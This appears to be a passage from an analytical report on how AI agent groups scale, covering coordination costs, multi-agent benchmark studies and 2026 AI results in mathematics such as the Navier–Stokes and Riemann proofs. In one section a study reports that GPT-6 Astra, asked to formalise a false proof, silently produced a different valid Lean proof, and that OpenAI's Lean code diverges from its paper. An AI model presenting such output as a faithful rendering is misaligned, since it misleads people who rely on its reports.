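For additive work, such as fixing unrelated bugs, the copies don't need to differ. Bertalanič and Fortuna recommend dividing up the work when models agree on nearly everything, because *N* agents working on *N* problems would be about as accurate on each as *N* agents working on one, and would get through *N* times as many. Running more copies still wouldn't fix the bugs that the model can't fix.

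## What organised groups of agents add

Unlike copies that work separately, agents that communicate can divide up a large job, check each other's work and build on each other's partial results.

Suppose a proof has ten steps, an agent gets each step right half the time, and one wrong step ruins the proof. Copies of the agent working separately would need about 1,000 complete attempts, on average, to produce a correct proof. If they can check each step and pass the correct ones on, they need an average of two tries per step, or 20 tries at single steps. This works only if the agents know what the steps are and can recognise when one is right. A single agent that kept each correct step could do the same, but more slowly.

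### The cost of coordination

Agents that are writing messages, reading reports or making plans aren't working on the task itself. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes this lost time with two simple models. In both, each communication channel takes up a fraction *c* of an agent's time.

If everyone talks to everyone, each of *n* agents has *n* − 1 channels. The share of time that goes on coordination is then

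**c(n − 1)**

In a reporting tree, each agent talks only to its manager and to any agents it manages. The whole group has just *n* − 1 channels, each with an agent at either end, so the average share is

**2c(n − 1)/n**

This stays below 2*c* however large the group gets. The table assumes that *c* is 5 percent, or three minutes of every hour.

| | 9 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone: time on coordination | 40% | 4,995%, which is impossible |
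| Everyone talks to everyone: work left over | 5.4 agents' worth | none |
| Reporting tree: time on coordination | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| Reporting tree: work left over | 8.2 agents' worth | 900 agents' worth |

If every agent talks to every other, the group's output peaks at 5.5 agents' worth of work, with 10 or 11 members. With 21 members, talking takes up all their time.

The tree looks far better on average, but managers have many more channels than the agents below them. If all 999 other agents reported to one boss, the boss would need fifty times as many hours as it has. If each manager had ten reports instead, a thousand agents would need four levels, and a manager in the middle would spend 55 percent of its time on its 11 channels. A discovery at the bottom would pass through two managers before it reached the top, and each might leave out the detail that mattered. Agents in a tree spend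 less time communicating because most of them know very little about what the others are doing.

Messages also take up room in an agent's context. *s³* (2026) points out that if each of *N* agents sends one message to every other agent, the group must handle *N*(*N* − 1) deliveries. That is 72 for nine agents and 999,000 for a thousand.

Agents change how they communicate as their group grows. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) studied coding teams of up to sixteen agents. When teams grew from eight to sixteen agents, messages to a particular teammate fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while messages to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. Messages also got shorter.

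Zarov and colleagues combine these costs with the limit on how far a task can be divided. Suppose a fraction *f* of the work can be shared out. Each agent spends a fraction *w* of its time on the task, and a fraction *u* of that work is useful, because some of it duplicates what others have done or gets in their way. Coordination also causes a delay *d*, measured as a fraction of the time that one agent would need alone. The group's time, relative to the single agent's, is then

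**time = (1 − f) + f/(nwu) + d**

For example, suppose eight agents can share 80 percent of a job, spend 70 percent of their time on that part and do useful work in 80 percent of that time. Suppose also that delays add 10 percent of the time one agent would take to do the whole job. The group finishes in 48 percent of the time one agent would take, and adding more agents could not get this below 30 percent. If the delay (*d*) is at least as large as the part of the job that can be shared (*f*), a group of any size is slower than one agent.

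### Where small groups gained and lost

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with small groups in 260 configurations. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks, and five arrangements:

- one agent alone
- separate agents, whose answers the system strings together without comparing them
- agents under an orchestrator, which assigns the work and combines the results
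- agents that debate with each other
- a mixture of orchestrator and debate.

Every arrangement had the same total budget, so each member of a group could do less thinking than an agent working alone. The table gives average success rates. I calculated the figures marked "about" from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Tasks | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (orchestrator) | about 55% (separate) |
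| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (debate) | about 21% (separate) |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (debate) | about 56% (separate) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (mixture) | 44.4% (separate) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (separate) | 27.8% (orchestrator) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (mixture) | 17.0% (separate) |

The groups did best where the work divided naturally. In financial analysis, one agent could read the regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator combined what they found. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. Groups with an orchestrator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could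 already see the inventory.

Working in a group lowered performance by 0.3 percent on average across all the tasks and arrangements. But each attempt had a budget of only about 4,800 tokens, roughly a twentieth of the least that GPT-5 used on METR's hour-long software tasks. The study shows how best to split a few minutes of thinking, whereas a company with a large cluster can give every extra agent a full budget of its own.

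Kim and colleagues also argue that extra agents help less as the single agent gets better, and start to do harm once it succeeds about 45 percent of the time. This rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task set in the software and command-line tests. But the regression term that directly measures this effect is no longer significant after they correct for testing many predictors at once, or after they allow for results on the same task set being related. The table also shows exceptions. Debate helped with office work even though one agent already succeeded 63 percent of the time, and an orchestrator made results worse on command-line tasks even though one agent succeeded only 34 percent of the time.

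Even if the rule is right, it is only a weak reason not to use groups for research. A single agent usually fails at the most important research problems, so its success rate on them is well below 45 percent. Whether those problems can be divided into parts probably matters more than that threshold.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested discussion without division of labour. One to eight copies of a model took turns to speak for three rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the first copy then gave the answer. The number of tokens grew with the square of the group's size. Groups of small models only got worse as they grew. Groups of larger models often improved at first and then declined, and one larger model's score on logical reasoning fell by 27 percentage points between one agent and eight.

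On a philosophy question, groups of four or five agents filled the discussion with apologies and praise, and some agents confused two of Aristotle's concepts. With eight agents, so many repeated the right answer that the group still chose it.

Longer conversations might have caused the decline, so Li and colleagues added filler text to give every group the same context length. One model's accuracy on algebra still rose to 72.5 percent with four agents and then fell to 64.7 percent with eight. But each figure is based on 17 questions asked three times, so the fall amounts to four answers out of 51. The models also dated from 2024, and nobody had trained them to work in groups.

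Other studies give mixed results on whether larger groups eventually perform worse. In *MECoBench* (2026), agents working in simulated physical environments again shared a fixed budget, and performance rose and then fell as the group grew from one agent to five. In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of an agent exchanged findings through a shared hub, and results improved as the team grew, whichever rule picked the final answer. A decline is therefore not inevitable, at least in small teams.

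### A model trained to work in an organisation

People learn to work in organisations over many years, but most of these experiments told models to cooperate in a group without training them to do so. Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, trained a model called Avalon-M1-Mini to work in an organisation. It has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. The agents share files and a message board, and each can read everything the others have written.

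The training used reinforcement learning on 147 kinds of task, including writing software, trading and research. Every agent in an organisation received the same reward, based on the organisation's overall result. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, gave the agents a reason to work in parallel. The developers also penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than they were allowed.

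The organisations changed as training went on. In software projects, lead engineers rose from about 1 to 11 percent of hires. The share of organisations in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent. In one mathematics task, one agent's proof relied on the claim that however you colour the numbers 1 to 5 with two colours, two different numbers of one colour add up to a third number of that colour. A critic found a counterexample, with 1, 2 and 4 in red and 3 and 5 in blue. The team submitted another agent's proof instead and got full marks. Copies of one model can evidently catch each other's mistakes, even though they tend to make the same ones, because finding a counterexample is a different task from writing the proof.

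After training, an organisation with eight specialists beat a single agent running the same model on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. On a set of 30 olympiad-level proof problems, its score rose from 23.8 to 39.0 percent. Organisations with two and four specialists scored higher on these problems, at 43.7 and 45.2 percent respectively.

There was no such gain in coding. On command-line tasks, the score fell from 48.3 percent for one agent to 41.6 percent for the organisation of eight. On a set of 51 difficult software problems, one agent solved 14, an organisation with two specialists solved 18, and one with eight solved 12. Programmers who edit the same files can easily break each other's work, whereas people researching different parts of a report rarely do.

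Two other models without this training did worse as organisations of eight than as single agents on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. The researchers caution that these models may simply have struggled with unfamiliar tools. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that AI groups will always show the losses found in earlier studies.

### More tokens or real cooperation?

An organisation of nine agents also does far more thinking than one agent. To separate the effect of organisation from the effect of extra thinking, Zarov and colleagues made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. They also ran eight separate agents and had another copy of the model choose among their answers.

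| Tasks | One agent | One agent, same tokens as the organisation | Eight separate agents | Organisation of eight specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional work | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| Finding facts on the web | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |

The extra tokens accounted for almost all of the improvement on proofs, about three quarters of it on professional work, and only a sixth on web searches. Over the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the single agent and the researchers ran this test, the extra tokens recovered about four fifths of the total gain.

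The remaining fifth is a rough estimate of how much cooperation improved the answers. It could be too high, because the comparison counts only the tokens that agents write, and members of an organisation also read each other's messages. The model may also have had less practice at working alone, since about 90 percent of the training tokens came from groups.

Across 14 benchmarks, the organisation's average lead over the separate agents was less than one point. The separate agents did best on web searches, where one lucky attempt is enough and the right answer is easy to recognise. The organisation did much better on professional work, which requires combining several pieces.

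The larger benefit was speed. The organisation's nine agents reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent, for example in 48 minutes rather than 132 on each proof problem. These times assume that every agent writes 50 tokens a second and that no request has to queue. The gain is much less than the ninefold speedup that nine agents would give if the work divided perfectly among them.

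The four-fifths figure shows that a small group is not much cleverer than a single agent given more time. For a task that takes an hour or two, a company might well choose the slower single agent. But it would need many agents to finish a project that would take one agent ten thousand years.

The largest groups did not clearly do better on longer tasks. On research and engineering problems that ran for up to 12 hours, organisations with two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 24 minutes. They finished with scores of 19.2 and 19.8 percent, against 18.5 percent for the single agent and 18.1 percent for the organisation with eight. Zarov and colleagues warn against reading much into such small differences.

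### How output grows with the size of a group

Coordination took up 12 percent of working time in organisations with one specialist and 30 percent in those allowed eight. The reporting-tree formula fits these figures well if *c* is about 16 percent, while the formula for everyone talking to everyone fits worse than a flat line. But the fit depends on counting the use of shared documents as coordination. Without that, the average share falls from about 21 percent to about 12.5 percent. In larger teams, specialists also spent more of their time dealing with each other directly, which would not happen in a pure tree.

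Zarov and colleagues fitted a power law in which output grows as *N* to the power *b*, where *N* is the number of agents and *b* is the *scaling exponent*. If *b* is 1, doubling the number of agents doubles the output, and if it is below 1, output less than doubles. Lines of code grew with the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one.

The exponent was 0.66 in open-ended tasks, where many strategies work, and 0.31 in tasks with a fixed answer or specification. This difference is partly to be expected, since rebuilding an existing program takes a limited amount of code. Lines of code are also a poor measure of value, and more code did not bring higher scores on the coding benchmarks.

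Another problem with these exponents, the researchers point out, is that *N* leaves out the chief executive. Going from one specialist to eight raises the total number of agents from two to nine, a factor of 4.5. Even if output were exactly proportional to the total number of agents, counting only specialists would give an exponent of about 0.73. The 0.66 for open-ended tasks is not far below that, so the larger organisations may have lost little output per agent.

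Human groups show both kinds of growth. The table uses figures that Zarov and colleagues collected from earlier research.

| Output | Size of group | Exponent | Effect of doubling the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, fixed tasks | AI specialists | 0.31 | 1.2 times |
| Code, open-ended tasks | AI specialists | 0.66 | 1.6 times |
| Force on a rope | People pulling | about 0.65 | 1.6 times |
| Work on open-source software | Developers | about 1.33 | 2.5 times |
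| New patents | Population of US cities | 1.27 | 2.4 times |

The figure for open-source software, which comes from a 2014 study by Didier Sornette and colleagues, is disputed. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues later studied 58 projects and found that output per developer fell as teams grew.

That agrees better with Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, he argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced members have to stop work to train the newcomers, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team. A new copy of a model is already trained, though it still has to read up on the project.

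Brooks favoured a "surgical team", an idea he credited to Harlan Mills, in which one programmer writes the central code and the others support that person. Avalon's organisations moved towards this arrangement. Their lead engineers did about twice as much building work as other specialists and spent only 6.5 percent of their actions on coordination.

Research on cities by Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues seems more encouraging for large groups. A city with ten times the population produces about 19 times as many patents. But it also has about 22 times as many workers in private research and development (an exponent of 1.34), so it produces about 15 percent fewer patents per worker. Large cities may therefore produce more patents because researchers gather there, and not because each researcher achieves more. A city's inventors also have no common plan. They work on thousands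 of separate projects and can ignore most of their neighbours.

Group size may also affect what kind of research people do. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans published a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They took it as a sign that a paper had opened a new direction when later work cited it without also citing the earlier work it was based on. Small teams tended to open new directions, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. Most of the difference appeared when the same people moved between smaller and larger teams, so it was not mainly due to different people choosing different teams. However, citations are an indirect measure of originality, and people were not randomly assigned to teams.

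If agents behave in the same way, a company with 10,000 of them might do better to run a thousand groups of ten than one team. That would reduce the work of coordinating agents, but it would also bring back the problem of separate copies, because a thousand groups of the same model might all pursue the same idea.

### From nine agents to thousands

Applying Avalon's exponents to much larger groups produces figures that mean little. With 10,000 specialists, an exponent of 0.41 would give about 44 times the output of one specialist, and 0.66 would give about 440 times.

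A power law that fits small groups well can still be badly wrong for large ones. The imaginary organisation whose output is exactly proportional to its total number of agents shows an exponent of 0.73 between one and eight specialists. Extending that exponent to 10,000 specialists predicts about 830 times the output of the organisation with one specialist, but the true figure is about 5,000 times.

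Real groups would also have to change their structure as they grew. Eight specialists can all read the lead engineer's work, and the lead can keep track of theirs, but this wouldn't be possible with thousands. The organisation would need more layers of management, and the model hasn't been trained to work in an organisation that large. The tasks would have to change as well, because a program that keeps eight agents busy doesn't contain enough work for 10,000. A larger and more varied project might be easier to divide among agents than the ones in the experiment, so the exponents could be too low as easily as too high.

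According to Zarov and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 describes teams of one to a hundred agents working on 24-hour tasks, with scores that kept rising but by less and less. On one set of formal proofs, a team of a hundred organised itself into two tiers, with about a dozen agents leading the rest. OpenAI has used a group of about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem, but it did not try the problem with one agent, so that result can't be used to estimate an exponent either.

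## What AI agents have achieved in mathematics, and at what scale

In September 2026, a group of 10,000 OpenAI agents produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Their work is the largest reported test of whether copies of a model can together do something human society had not done. Mathematics suits such a test because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it.

The usual checker is Lean, a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI writes out every step of a proof. A small program called the kernel then confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, because a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Such reliable checking makes mathematics an unusually favourable field for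 large groups of agents, so their success there is weaker evidence about how they would do in fields without it.

### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can, according to the equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so such a "blow-up" would mean the equations sometimes fail. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

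The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them counts as a solution. Proving A or B means showing that the flow always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid. Proving C or D means showing that a blow-up can happen, and the proof may include an outside force as long as the force is smooth.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the run went:

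1. On 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August and decided to try it on every open Millennium problem and a few others.
2. They divided the agents into groups. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their own group. Some groups got versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others got C and D.
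3. They also set some "easier" problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity (a fluid's internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and showed that a blow-up can happen with no outside force at all.
4. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to read. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched the agents to it.
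5. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and put them into new prompts for the others.
6. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents had started, a group that had received such prompts found a proof of version C, which also gave version D. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the result in Lean and checking it.

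The winning group had about 10,000 agents running at once. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

### How much work was it?

If 10,000 agents ran for all 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 agent-hours, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year 440 years. Each agent would have written 13 million tokens, or about 41 a second, which is close to the speed at which companies serve large models to customers.

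These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The count of 10,000 agents is a round number for one group, while the 130 billion tokens may include other groups' work on the same problem. Researchers also moved agents onto the problem partway through. If the Euler run took the first 50 hours, the large group may have existed for only the last 38. It would then have worked for 380,000 agent-hours, or 190 working years, and each agent would have written about 95 tokens a second.

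An agent-hour also isn't equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's time. The run's 130 billion tokens correspond to between 65 and 650 working years at GPT-5's rate on METR's software tasks, or about 2,200 at the speed of human thought. Neither conversion was made for mathematics, but both suggest that the run did more work than one person could do in a career.

The work was cheap for its size. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share comes to $6.5 million, or about $15,000 for each of the 440 working years. The true cost could be higher, because the internal model may be more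 expensive to run than Astra and the calculation leaves out the text that agents read, or lower, because the public price includes a profit.

The number of chips is harder to estimate. In the earlier example, 10,000 agents would run on only 800 chips. But OpenAI's internal model is probably much larger than that example's, and research agents have long contexts, so the real number could be many times higher.

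The agents sent an average of 270 messages each, or about three an hour, so they didn't all talk to each other. If every agent had sent one message to each of the others, they would have sent 100 million in total. Even if the average message was 1,000 tokens long, messages made up only about 2 percent of the agents' output, though reading them took more tokens than writing them.

### What did ten thousand agents add?

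Nobody knows whether a smaller group would have succeeded. Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI never tried a single agent, citing an interview that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 17 September.

The clearest benefit of using many agents was that it saved time. One agent writing 41 tokens a second would need 100 years to write 130 billion tokens, though it might not have needed all of them. Some groups were trying to prove that blow-ups never happen without an outside force, and much of the other work presumably led nowhere. If only 1 percent of the tokens were necessary, a single agent could have written them in a year, provided it somehow knew which 1 percent.

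The Euler result suggests that the model's ability mattered a great deal. About 100 agents reached it in 5,000 agent-hours (two and a half working years), less than a hundredth of the labour that went into Navier–Stokes. The Euler question was also famous, and OpenAI had not expected to solve it. Because of the switch to a better model mid-run, we also cannot separate the effect of more agents from the effect of better ones.

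OpenAI chose its target after seeing early results, which makes the run look more reliable than it was. The agents used about 170 billion tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI reported only one solution from that work, the Euler one. Researchers took agents away from the other Millennium problems, so this wasn't a fair trial of them. Still, someone who hears only about Navier–Stokes may overestimate the chance that 10,000 agents would solve the next problem of this kind.

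OpenAI's staff organised the run's 10,000 copies. They chose the problems and which version each group got, decided when to move agents, and carried ideas from group to group. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) accurately describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The staff kept the groups apart and passed on only the best ideas, which made the groups similar to the large, partly connected ones that did best in Derex and Boyd's experiment. Separating them may have stopped every copy from following the same idea, but OpenAI didn't run a comparison to test this. The agents therefore solved the problem as part of a project that included OpenAI's staff.

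### What people had already worked out

The proof uses an approach that two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed over several years. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls it "forcing". A mathematician can pick almost any flow, put it into the equations and calculate the outside force that would produce it. If the flow blows up, the force normally does too. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up but whose enormous terms cancel so exactly that the remaining force stays smooth.

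Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same approach. On 7 September, the night before OpenAI's announcement, they made public a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that the rumours OpenAI heard were about their work, although the pair had not solved Navier–Stokes at that point.

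Buckmaster suspects OpenAI learned which direction to take from his and Alpöge's work. He says OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their progress had reached the company. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the result. He said the model had solved the Euler problem by completely different means, but Scientific American reports that the full Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to theirs. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely.

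The dispute may never be settled, but OpenAI's own account shows that the rumour mattered. An organisation that thinks a rival has just solved a famous problem has good reason to believe the problem can be solved now, and to spend millions of dollars on it. Mathematicians who worked on Navier–Stokes in earlier decades didn't have that information.

On 20 November, 73 days after OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If they would have finished on the same date even without OpenAI's proof, the 10,000 agents brought a solution forward by about ten weeks. The true gain could be longer, because by then the two mathematicians knew that a proof existed and could read it. They also had AI tools themselves, so the gain over mathematicians without any AI was probably much greater.

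### The code and the paper

OpenAI published a proof written as an ordinary mathematical paper and a Lean version of the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean version doesn't confirm the written proof.

They illustrate the problem with a school-level example. The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of this, which used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Lean accepted that proof, but this is not evidence that the original argument was valid.

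They found at least two places in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof where the paper and the Lean code differ. One step needs a bound on the size of a function. According to the paper, this bound follows from information about four extra derivatives, which measure how sharply another function varies, but the Lean code uses five. The Lean result is therefore weaker than the paper's. At another step, on the fluid's pressure, the code proves a different bound by a different argument.

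Bastounis and his co-authors accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the paper still needs ordinary peer review. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, a computer has checked only the proof that is harder to read.

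The theorem looks secure, but it applies only to a fluid acted on by an outside force. It satisfies the official wording of the problem, and OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. It doesn't settle whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force, which is the question in versions A and B.

### The results of October

AI solved its first fairly famous open problem in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a question about distances between points in a plane. Five months later, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, all by the same unreleased model that had worked on Navier–Stokes. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs. Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706 and says that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop".

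On 26 October OpenAI announced three larger results, which Hindustan Times describes:

- A proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The conjecture grew out of a puzzle about how little area a needle can sweep out while turning round. Mathematicians had previously proved it for up to three dimensions.
- A disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that no algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles faster than a particular limit. Most computer scientists had assumed that it was true.
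- A proof that Yang–Mills theory, on which much of particle physics rests, is mathematically sound. This is part of another Millennium problem, which also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", meaning that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero.

OpenAI released the model's output for the first two so that experts could study it. It withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof and gave it to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. The result is only a claim for now, because nobody outside can check the proof.

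We can't compare these results by scale from OpenAI's announcements either. A company that publishes hundreds of proofs could report which problems one agent solved and which needed a thousand. We would learn far more from that about how much the number of agents matters than from a proof of another famous theorem.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The most famous result, which came from another company, concerns the Riemann Hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed this conjecture about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, in 1859. A formula called the zeta function contains information about how the primes are spread out. The hypothesis says that all the places where the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single straight line. If it is true, mathematicians can say how closely their estimates of the number of primes match the actual count.

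On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a proof. He released Lean code but no readable paper. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The main work had begun on 6 October, and the decisive steps came on 15 and 16 November.

Alpöge chose the direction of the research, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. One of Claude's suggestions was about the length of a chain of operations called theta lifts. Alpöge wrote in his statement, quoted in IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted he hadn't mastered some of the mathematics in the proof.

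Comparing one mathematician and Claude with OpenAI's 10,000 agents doesn't show how much scale matters, because the reports don't give the number of Claude agents. "Claude" may mean one agent or a great many copies. The name was misleading in an earlier Anthropic project, where it covered several agents. In that project, in August, Claude failed to prove the Riemann Hypothesis but found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic describes the session as one long conversation between a person and a coordinating agent, lasting 54 hours over three days. The coordinator did almost none of the mathematics. It launched other agents, gave each a written brief, and told them which earlier reports to read.

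The length of the Riemann code is weak evidence of the project's scale. If each line averages ten tokens, which is a guess, the code contains about 174 million tokens. One agent writing 40 tokens a second would need 50 days to write it, longer than the project took. So either several agents worked at once or a program generated much of the code. The total is about one 750th of what OpenAI's agents wrote for Navier–Stokes, but it excludes the ideas that Alpöge and Claude tried and abandoned.

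| Result | People and agents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Euler blow-up, no outside force | OpenAI staff and nearly 100 agents | about 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up, with outside force | OpenAI staff and about 10,000 agents | 88 hours, plus 17 for Lean |
| Zeros of the zeta function (August) | one person, a coordinator and other agents | 54 hours |
| Riemann Hypothesis | one mathematician and an unknown number of agents | about six weeks |

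Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of theorems, confirmed the proof the next day. Lean alone wouldn't reveal whether the code proved a subtly different statement, assumed something that still needed a proof, or passed because of a bug in Lean itself. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the statement is Mathlib's standard version of the hypothesis and that the proof relies only on Lean's three usual assumptions. Checkers built independently of Lean also accepted the proof, one in just over three minutes.

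The proof also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis, but only for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

One person working without AI may have solved the Riemann Hypothesis before the AI did. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it. Long drafts on famous problems often contain a gap, and no computer has checked this one.

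### Proofs that people cannot yet use

Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why something is true, so that they can use its ideas elsewhere. By that standard, the AI results of 2026 have delivered little so far. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that mathematicians had learned little from the solution.

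The Riemann proof is harder still to learn from. Alpöge mentioned a 250,000-page explanation but later said he was joking. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he also conceded that the Lean code is "full of garbage" and suggested that much of it may be unnecessary. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft guide to the methods. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University expects the proof to satisfy him because it passed the computer check, but he says in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* that he doesn't understand it yet.

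At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that AI companies were flooding their field with papers that people can hardly read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a specialist in Lean, said the companies were doing only one part of the job. The rest takes scarce human time. If a company can produce 700 results in a month and specialists need months to understand one of them, more agents will mainly add to the backlog, unless agents also get good at explaining their results.

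Some uses of a proof don't require understanding it. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what follows if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, and those conclusions no longer depend on an unproved assumption. An agent can also build on a Lean proof without finding it elegant. So the delay in human understanding may slow human mathematics much more than it slows AI mathematics.

A readable version would also help mathematicians tell whether the code contains new mathematics. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that people value problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If the 17 million lines contain such an idea, the obstacle Claude and Alpöge overcame was one of ability. If they mostly combine known methods, the obstacle was closer to the amount of work,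 which was more than any human had been willing or able to do. The code is too long and messy for anyone to tell yet which is the case.

### Are these society-level accomplishments?

The Riemann Hypothesis went unsolved for 167 years and Navier–Stokes for about 90, so both qualify by the number of generations but not by the number of people. The specialists who work on blow-ups in fluids probably number in the hundreds, so 440 working years may be comparable to their total work in a year. Matching them is far easier than matching the workforce of the Manhattan Project. Both cases fit well with Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could overtake society most easily in small fields that need little equipment.

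AI's 706 results amount to less than 1 percent of the roughly 100,000 papers mathematicians publish each year, but its share of mathematical output is much larger if results are weighted by fame. People had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in the 26 years since Clay listed them. Projects using AI then produced computer-checked solutions to two more in less than three months.

It is much less clear how many years AI saved, because a result can arrive decades before people expected it and still only months before somebody else would have found it. Forecasters were certainly surprised. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050, and experienced forecasters interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave only a 10 percent chance that anybody would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. But for Navier–Stokes,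 the lead over Buckmaster and Alpöge was about ten weeks. For the Riemann Hypothesis, if Masullo's draft is correct, AI saved no time in finding a proof, though it did produce the first computer-checked one.

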